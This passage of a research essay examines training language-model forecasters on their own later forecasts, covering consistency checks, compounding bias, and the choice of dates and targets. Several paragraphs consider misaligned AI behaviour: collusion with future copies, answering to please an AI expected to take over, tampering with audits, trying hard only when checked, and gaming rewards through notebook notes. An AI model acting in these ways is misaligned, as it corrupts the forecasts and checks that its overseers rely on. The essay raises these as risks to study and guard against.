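| October 7 | Whether the candidate will win | 70% | She wins (100%) | 0.09 |

Every reward now arrives a month after the answer. If Requiem had forecast 85% in August to sound decisive, it would have received a penalty of 0.0625 in September.

The best answer in October is the candidate's chance of winning, given what anyone can know by then. In August and September, the best answer is the average of the possible next answers. By the law of iterated expectations, this average is her chance of winning given the evidence so far. The developers explain to the model why this makes an unbiased forecast its best strategy.

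Arun acknowledges that this is TD(0) without discounting, but calls it *elicitation*, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. The promise of a reward might improve Requiem's answers before any training. If the model were not yet a good forecaster, the developers could train it on these rewards to improve its ability, and the method would be closer to ordinary TD learning.

The proposal is meant for a *myopic fitness-seeker*, a model that mainly pursues something like short-term reward or influence. It wouldn't help with a model that has a different aim, such as pleasing the person asking.

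Myopia also serves the same purpose as stop-gradient in ordinary training. A model that optimized the total penalty for the whole chain could lower it by making its later answers less informative, as in the earlier rain example, but a model that optimizes only the reward for its present answer gains nothing by doing this. Arun mentions that a model might collude with its future copies, but is unsure how serious this problem is.

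### What the proposal requires

The chain must end in a trustworthy outcome. Without one, the model could give any answers that agreed with each other. Arun worries especially about forecasts of AI takeover. If the model expects hostile AIs to control the rewards afterward, it may give whatever answer those AIs would reward. Developers could limit the method to events that resolve well before any takeover, or ask about early warning signs instead, such as the failure of safety measures.

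Measurements of the outcome can also be misleading. Suppose developers ask a forecaster which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, and they judge the techniques on models deliberately built to misbehave. Training then rewards the forecaster for naming the technique that does best on those test models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

The forecast must not have much effect on the event. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep deploying new systems cautiously. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides it can't risk slowing down alone, and speeds up too. The forecast comes true largely because the model made it. Any forecasting method has this problem, but it may get much harder to deal with if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

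Developers must also avoid training another system to get favorable forecasts. If they rewarded an AI whenever the forecaster predicted that the AI would look safe in a future audit, the AI could learn to tamper with the audit. Finally, the forecaster has to believe that the developers will do what they say. If it suspects that the exercise is a test and no later comparison will happen, it has the same incentive as before to write something impressive. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping commitments to their models.

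The method may be unnecessary. Developers can already train on events between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present, as Mantic did, and could extend that range to several years by training a model only on old text. This objection is strong for three-month forecasts, because developers could reward practice questions at that range immediately. It is weaker for a reward-seeking model that can tell practice questions from live ones, since it might try hard only when it expects its answer to be checked immediately. It is also weaker for ten-year forecasts, because past events can't provide practice at that range.

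Another objection concerns safety. People value myopic AI because it doesn't plan far ahead, but this method chains a myopic model's answers into long-range forecasts. Arun aims to get useful work from such models, and no single answer requires the model to care about the distant future. But anyone who receives the forecasts, including another AI, can use them to make long-range plans. The condition against training on the forecasts only partly deals with this risk.

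Arun reports no experiment, and biases can add up along the chain, as the next section discusses.

### Consistency between questions

Forecasts can also be inconsistent on a single day, as when a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. Forecasts that add up to 100% each day can still be inconsistent over time. For example, a model might give 60% and 40% on Monday and 80% and 20% on Tuesday, with the first figure rising like this every week.

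Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, the measure is

−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

This is zero when a + b = 1 and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They applied ten kinds of check to about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. With all checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions generated from news. A second measure, based on statistical error, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

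Results varied widely between checks. A check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on the first set of questions. The check on opposites gave 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Part of the link exists because stronger models do better at both tasks.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

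FutureSearch checked forecasts for implausible combinations as well as logical contradictions. For example, a model might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply that Austria is almost certainly the target of any such invasion. FutureSearch had a reviewing model find and correct such cases, and measured inconsistency by how much the corrections changed the forecasts.

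Among nine forecasting programs, the most consistent needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

The repairs also lowered the Brier score of all nine, by up to 0.003, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant. This may not contradict Paleka and colleagues' result. Their adjustments only made the probabilities consistent with one another, while a reviewer also applies judgment about the world, such as that an invasion of Austria is unlikely. For the same reason, FutureSearch's measure may partly reflect how much a program's forecasts differ from those of a capable reviewer.

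Training on outcomes can itself reduce contradictions. For *OpenForecaster*, it reduced them by 15% overall on the betting measure, but increased contradictions between answers to opposite questions by 46%.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable correlation between accuracy and consistency over time for language-model forecasters. The closest of Paleka and colleagues' checks tests whether the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities with and without a second event, weighted by the probability of each case. If the second event is tomorrow's news, this tests temporal consistency by asking hypothetical questions today instead of waiting for the news. On the betting measure, the correlation between this check and the Brier score was 0.20 for questions from forecasting sites and −0.11 for questions from news. On the statistical measure, the correlations were 0.77 and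 0.06.

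## Do the guarantees carry over to language-model forecasts?

The argument for training a language model's early forecasts toward its later ones is that the later forecasts are better informed, so this training improves the early ones.

The claim about later forecasts has good support, at least for models that can search the news. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 resolved events on several dates each, using a news archive that stopped at each date. Their average Brier score, calculated as in *AlphaBet*, improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without search tools, it stayed near 0.769, about what a forecaster would get by spreading probability evenly over the answers. Improvement also depended on new evidence. From one date to the next, the score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of steps with the most new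 evidence and by only 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

Being more accurate doesn't automatically make a forecast a good target. The argument also needs these premises:

1. Both forecasts concern the same event.
2. The later forecast uses everything the earlier one used.
3. The later forecast is right on average.
4. Some chains of forecasts end in outcomes.
5. Training samples the dates in proportion to how often they come up.
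6. Different questions share structure, so the model can apply what it learns from one to another.

A correction can move a forecast in the wrong direction if the earlier and later forecasts concern different events, if evidence is lost between them, or if the later forecast is biased. Using actual outcomes and sampling cases in proportion to how often they occur keeps repeated corrections from producing wrong forecasts. Any advantage over training on outcomes would come from shared structure.

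### Keeping the event the same

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives an example of a training question about whether the Trump administration will officially announce a suspension or termination of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model forecasts from news published up to January 15. If it forecasts again on February 1, both forecasts concern the same event, because the deadline is a fixed date rather than a number of weeks after each forecast.

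A small change in wording can break this. Suppose the February prompt asks whether the administration will "cut" the tariffs. If the chance of a suspension or termination is 10% and the chance of a smaller reduction is 20%, the correct February forecast is 30%. Training would then pull the January forecast away from its correct value of 10% and toward 30%.

Changing the list of answers has a similar effect. If a question about a party leadership contest gains a named candidate in February, the answer "someone else" covers fewer people than it did in January. This premise is easy to satisfy by copying the question, its answers and its resolution rules word for word, as Forecast-Dojo does.

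### Evidence that the later forecast leaves out

A news archive only grows, but a model that starts over on each date may not find the articles it found earlier. A later forecast can therefore be a bad target even if it's calibrated.

Suppose a newspaper reports a draft agreement in a quarter of tariff disputes. The tariffs end in 60% of the disputes with a report and in 20% of the others. The model's search finds an existing report half the time. When the search finds nothing, the right forecast is about 26% rather than 20%, because the model may have missed a report.

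In January the model finds the report and correctly forecasts 60%. In February, with no other news, it searches again and forecasts 60% if it finds the report and 26% if it doesn't. These forecasts average 43%, so training lowers the January forecast from 60% to 43%. The law of iterated expectations doesn't apply here because February's evidence doesn't include January's. Training on outcomes would leave the forecast at 60%, because that is how often the tariffs end after the model finds a report.

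A developer could put January's articles into the February prompt, but the model also has to use them well. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 models either the latest news item or every item since the first forecast. The full sequence didn't consistently help, and it often made the larger models worse at moving their forecasts in the right direction. They sometimes changed their forecasts in response to minor news when the human forecasters had not. The models were small by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

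Notes from earlier dates are another way to carry evidence forward. In Forecast-Dojo, a notebook improved the Brier scores of six models and worsened the scores of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but mainly because it gave fewer unusable answers. The difference almost disappeared when Ye and colleagues compared only the cases where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook.

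Developers can use resolved questions to check whether later forecasts have lost evidence. If a mixture of the earlier and later forecasts predicts outcomes better than the later forecast alone, the later one is missing evidence that the earlier one reflected.

### A bias that every forecast shares

Suppose the right forecast for the tariff question is 30% in January, and February's news will change it to 50% or 10% with equal probability. If a model's forecasts are ten points too high on both dates, they will be 40% in January and either 60% or 20% in February. The TD error is +20 or −20 points and averages zero, so training toward February's forecast leaves the January bias in place.

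All the forecasts come from the same model, so they may share a bias. The training text might cause this if, say, newspapers write more about agreements between governments than about talks that fail. Collecting more forecasts from the model wouldn't reveal the bias.

A bias that changes over time does show up in TD errors. If the model's forecasts are ten points too high a month before the deadline but correct the day before, they will fall by ten points on average in between, and training can carry that correction back to earlier dates. Including a forecast made shortly before the question resolves therefore helps, because the answer is often nearly clear by then. The last forecast still needs the outcome as its target, because a model can remain biased to the end.

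### Open questions and early resolutions

If a developer trains a model only on questions that are still open, every target is another forecast, so forecasts that start ten percentage points too high can stay that way indefinitely.

Adding the questions that have resolved so far can introduce a new bias. Suppose we pose 1,000 questions in January about whether various events will happen by December 31, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A question resolves yes as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. By the end of June, 150 questions have resolved, all of them yes. A model trained only on those outcomes would learn to answer 100%.

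*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found traces of this problem in published datasets. One dataset included questions that had resolved within a certain period even if their deadlines were much later, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early. In another dataset, at least 10% of questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by the cutoff date.

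Later forecasts offer a way to use the 850 questions that are still open. Another 150 of those events will happen by December, so the right June forecast for an open question is 150/850, or about 18%. January's forecasts then have a target of 1 for the resolved questions and 0.18 for the open ones:

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.30

This is the right January forecast, and the developer didn't have to wait until December. But it depends on the June forecasts being right. If the model forecast 50% in June, January's average target would be 57.5%. The model has to learn its June forecasts from older questions that ran to their deadlines.

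Selecting questions by when they opened is therefore safer than selecting them by when they resolved. Forecast-Dojo requires its training events to open and close between June 2025 and February 2026. If a market closes as soon as its event happens, a question that opened in January with a June deadline can enter the training set only if the answer was yes.

Filtering out easy questions can also introduce bias. Forecast-Dojo removes events where the market gave the correct answer a probability near 100%. Suppose the cutoff were 95%, and the market gave 100 events a 97% chance each. If 97 of them happened, the filter would remove those and keep the three that didn't. The remaining data would suggest that near-certain events never happen. The size of the effect depends on the cutoff and on which part of the price history the filter examines. A filter that used only the price on the forecast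 date, without checking the outcome, would avoid this bias.

### Choosing the dates

Early forecasts are the furthest from the outcome, so they depend on the model also learning from later ones. Training mostly on early dates may therefore fail to improve early forecasts.

Suppose one parameter raises or lowers all of a model's forecasts equally, and they start ten points too high. Each question has ten dates, and λ is 0. On the first nine dates, changing the parameter moves the forecast and its target by the same amount, so only the tenth date can correct the bias. Suppose each update on that date removes a tenth of the bias on average. The result after 1,000 updates depends on how many of them use the tenth date:

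| Share of updates on the last date | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| 10% | almost none |
| 1% | 3.5 points |
| 0% | 10 points |

Here, neglecting the last date only slows or prevents the correction. If the parameter moved later forecasts more than earlier ones, as in the flood example, the forecasts could diverge. That could happen in a model that reacts more strongly to evidence as the deadline approaches.

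The simplest safeguard is to train on complete chains, from the first date to the outcome. The training set Ye and colleagues used for *AlphaBet* has about four dates per event, so with λ = 0 about a quarter of the targets would be outcomes.

Choosing dates by how much news there was can also bias the targets. Suppose an event has a 10% chance today, and there is a 10% chance that a report within a week will raise the event's probability to 55%. If no report comes, the probability falls to 5%, so the average is still 10%. A dataset that kept every week with a report but only a third of the quiet weeks would have an average target of 17.5%. Skipping steps with little new evidence would be a mistake, even though the forecasts improve little there, because the chance of a sudden event should fall during quiet weeks.

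Forecast-Dojo divides each event's life into three to ten periods and chooses one date from each, favoring dates with large price changes or a lot of news. This works well for comparing models on the same dates. For TD training, though, it might select a day when the price jumped instead of later days when the price fell back. Dates chosen in advance, such as every Monday, avoid this risk.

### What different questions have in common

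No two world events have identical histories. As with the text classifiers, any advantage over training on outcomes must therefore come from the network treating different histories as similar.

For example, the model may have seen 50 trade disputes in which both governments announced a framework for an agreement, and the tariffs then ended in 80% of them. If a new dispute reaches this stage, 80% is probably a better target for the earlier forecasts than the dispute's actual outcome, because an estimate based on 50 cases has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while a single outcome has a standard deviation of 40 points.

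But suppose one government often announces frameworks and then abandons them, so that its tariffs end only 30% of the time. If the model doesn't distinguish this government from others, its 80% target is 50 points too high. A single outcome would be a better target, because it has no bias and its standard deviation, about 46 points, is smaller than that error. The model needs to generalize across disputes while still accounting for the differences that matter.

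The models trained on outcomes in the last section improved on events they hadn't seen, which is good evidence that models can transfer what they learn between questions. But it doesn't show that training on later forecasts transfers more than training on outcomes. Bootstrapping did improve accuracy in the text-classification experiments, which had thousands of texts with the same few labels. World events are more varied, and many questions can depend on the same election or war, so a thousand questions may contain much less information than a thousand separate texts.

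### How errors add up

Even if all six premises hold, training won't fit every target exactly. Small errors can build up when each forecast becomes part of the target for the one before it.

Suppose every trained forecast exceeds its average target by the same amount, ε. Let e_n be the error in the forecast made n steps before the last one, and let g_n be the error in its average target. Then e_n = g_n + ε at every step. The last forecast's target is the outcome, so g_0 = 0.

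Each earlier target is (1 − λ) times the next forecast plus λ times the next target. Its error is therefore

g_n = (1 − λ) e_{n−1} + λ g_{n−1} = g_{n−1} + (1 − λ) ε

Each step back adds (1 − λ)ε, so g_n = n(1 − λ)ε and

e_n = ε (1 + n(1 − λ))

If each forecast misses its target by one percentage point (ε = 0.01), the errors are:

| Steps before the last forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
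| 3 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 29 | 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.01 |

With λ = 0, if a question has daily forecasts for a month, the first forecast could have an error of 30 points. Questions in the *AlphaBet* training set have about four dates on average, which would limit the error to about four points.

Misses in random directions partly cancel. If they are independent from date to date and typically one point in size, the typical error ten steps back is about 3.3 points at λ = 0 and 1.2 points at λ = 0.8.

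λ = 1 always comes out best under the formula because the formula leaves out the noise in the outcomes. At λ = 0, the target ten steps back has a bias of 0.10, or 0.01 when squared. For an event with a 50% chance, the average of 25 outcomes has a variance of 0.25/25, which is also 0.01. If the model effectively had fewer than 25 comparable outcomes to learn from, the biased target could be better, provided the later forecasts contained little noise.

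Arun considers a different source of error in recursive forecasting: a model that wants a high reward but also prefers optimistic answers. Suppose it adds a bonus of b × p to the expected reward for answering p. If the average of its next answers will be μ, then under the Brier score it maximizes

−(p − μ)² + bp

The best answer is p = μ + b/2. Each answer in the chain adds another b/2, so the bias grows linearly, as in the formula above with λ = 0 and ε = b/2. Under the log score, the model maximizes

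μ log p + (1 − μ) log(1 − p) + bp

and the best answer satisfies

p = μ + b p(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly p = μ/(1 − b), so each answer is a constant multiple of the one after it, which is the exponential growth that Arun describes. With b = 0.2 and a true chance of 1%, the last answer in the chain is about 1.25%, and the answer ten steps earlier is about 10%. If a bias under the Brier score added the same 0.25 percentage points at each step, that earlier answer would be only 3.7%.

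The exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1 and each step adds less. The odds, p/(1 − p), do keep growing by a roughly constant factor. This danger of the log score is therefore greatest for long chains of forecasts about unlikely events.

Arun distinguishes biases that enter at every step, which compound, from errors that enter only once. If the model can't forecast an election well, the error in its last forecast carries back to earlier ones without growing. He also expects actual training to correct the compounding biases, because each biased answer differs from the next in a predictable direction. The formula supports this, because if every answer adds a point, each answer will be a point lower on average than the one before. But the trend may be hard to detect. If revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 400 independent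 revisions before an average change of one point is two standard errors from zero. A bias that is the same in every answer leaves no trend, so only the final outcome can correct it.

### Sampled answers and new model versions

A language model writes out its reasoning before it gives a probability, and the reasoning varies from run to run. If its forecasts vary around a correct 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, they add a variance of 0.01 to the target, which is fairly small compared with the outcome's variance of 0.21. Averaging four runs would reduce the added variance to 0.0025, but it wouldn't correct errors the runs share.

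Using the most confident run as the target would be worse than using a random one. With four runs varying around 70% as above, the one furthest from 50% averages about 80%. Training the previous forecast toward it makes that forecast too high, and choosing the most confident run again one date earlier could push the next target to about 90%. Q-learning tends to overestimate values for a similar reason.

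The developer also has to decide what to do when a run produces no usable answer. In Forecast-Dojo, this happened in 19% of gpt-oss-120b's forecasts with search tools but no notebook, and Ye and colleagues scored these as equal probability for every possible answer. That is reasonable for scoring, but using the same replacements as training targets would pull a correct yes/no forecast of 90% down to about 82%. Running the model again would usually be better.

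A new version of the model creates another difficulty. Suppose the old version says 40% in January and a new version says 55% in June. Sutton's rule for computing TD errors compares two predictions from the same weights, so the developer should also run the new version on January's evidence. If it says 54%, the change splits into two parts:

55 − 40 = (55 − 54) + (54 − 40)

Only one point of the change came from new evidence, and the other 14 came from replacing the model. If the new model is a better forecaster, moving the old forecast toward the new one could still help, but this is learning from a stronger model rather than from a later forecast. Arun counts model improvements between dates as part of what makes later answers better informed. That is reasonable if the new model is better, but outcomes are needed to confirm that it is.

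Rerunning the new version on January's evidence works only if its training text ends before January. Otherwise that text may include what happened in the spring, and the answer won't be a real January forecast.

### Settings for a first experiment

The evidence for the main design choices varies in strength:

| Choice | Supported by theorems | Supported by experiments | Only by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
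| λ | A higher λ improves the error bound for linear predictions with discounting | 0.8 to 0.98 worked best for classifying full texts | Any particular value for world events |
| Frozen copy for targets | Convergence for linear predictions, under extra conditions | Fewer excessive estimates in Atari games | Any benefit for forecasting |
| Stop-gradient | Without it, training on squared error can distort correct later forecasts | It often prevented collapse in small self-supervised models | Its use with written forecasts |
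| Share of resolved questions | In a table, every state must be able to reach an outcome | None | Any particular share |

The best values of λ for text can't be copied directly to forecasting, because they correspond to looking 5 to 50 tokens ahead, which is more steps than most forecasting questions have. With forecasts on four dates and λ = 0.95, the outcome makes up 86% of the first forecast's target, so training would differ little from using outcomes alone. The outcome's share falls to 51% at λ = 0.8 and 12.5% at λ = 0.5. A developer could try all three values and compare them with λ = 1 by scoring early forecasts on resolved questions that the model hasn't trained on.

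A frozen copy may be useful mainly because it saves money. Maystre and colleagues' classifiers could supply new targets at almost no cost, but a forecaster has to search and reason again for every date. In Forecast-Dojo, one forecast by GPT-5.5 without a notebook cost $5.85, so updating all 3,965 forecasts in the *AlphaBet* training set would cost about $23,000 each time. A small open model would be much cheaper, but storing its forecasts and updating them occasionally would still save computation.

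For written forecasts, stop-gradient means rewarding only the earlier forecast for matching the later one. The later forecast gets its own reward from whatever follows it. A notebook can undermine this separation. If the model writes "keep the forecast at 60%" in January and reads it in February, it can make the two forecasts agree without learning anything about tariffs. *AlphaBet* rewards each date separately, so such a note would earn no reward there. But if a developer shared rewards across dates and used later forecasts as targets, notes like this could increase the model's reward. It would be safer to give the model January's articles in February without January's forecast or conclusions.

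No theorem establishes how many questions need to have resolved. A cautious developer could start with complete chains and then hide the outcomes of half the questions, chosen at random. One model would train only on the half with outcomes, and another would also train toward later forecasts on the rest. If the second model made better early forecasts on new questions, unresolved questions would be worth adding to the training data.
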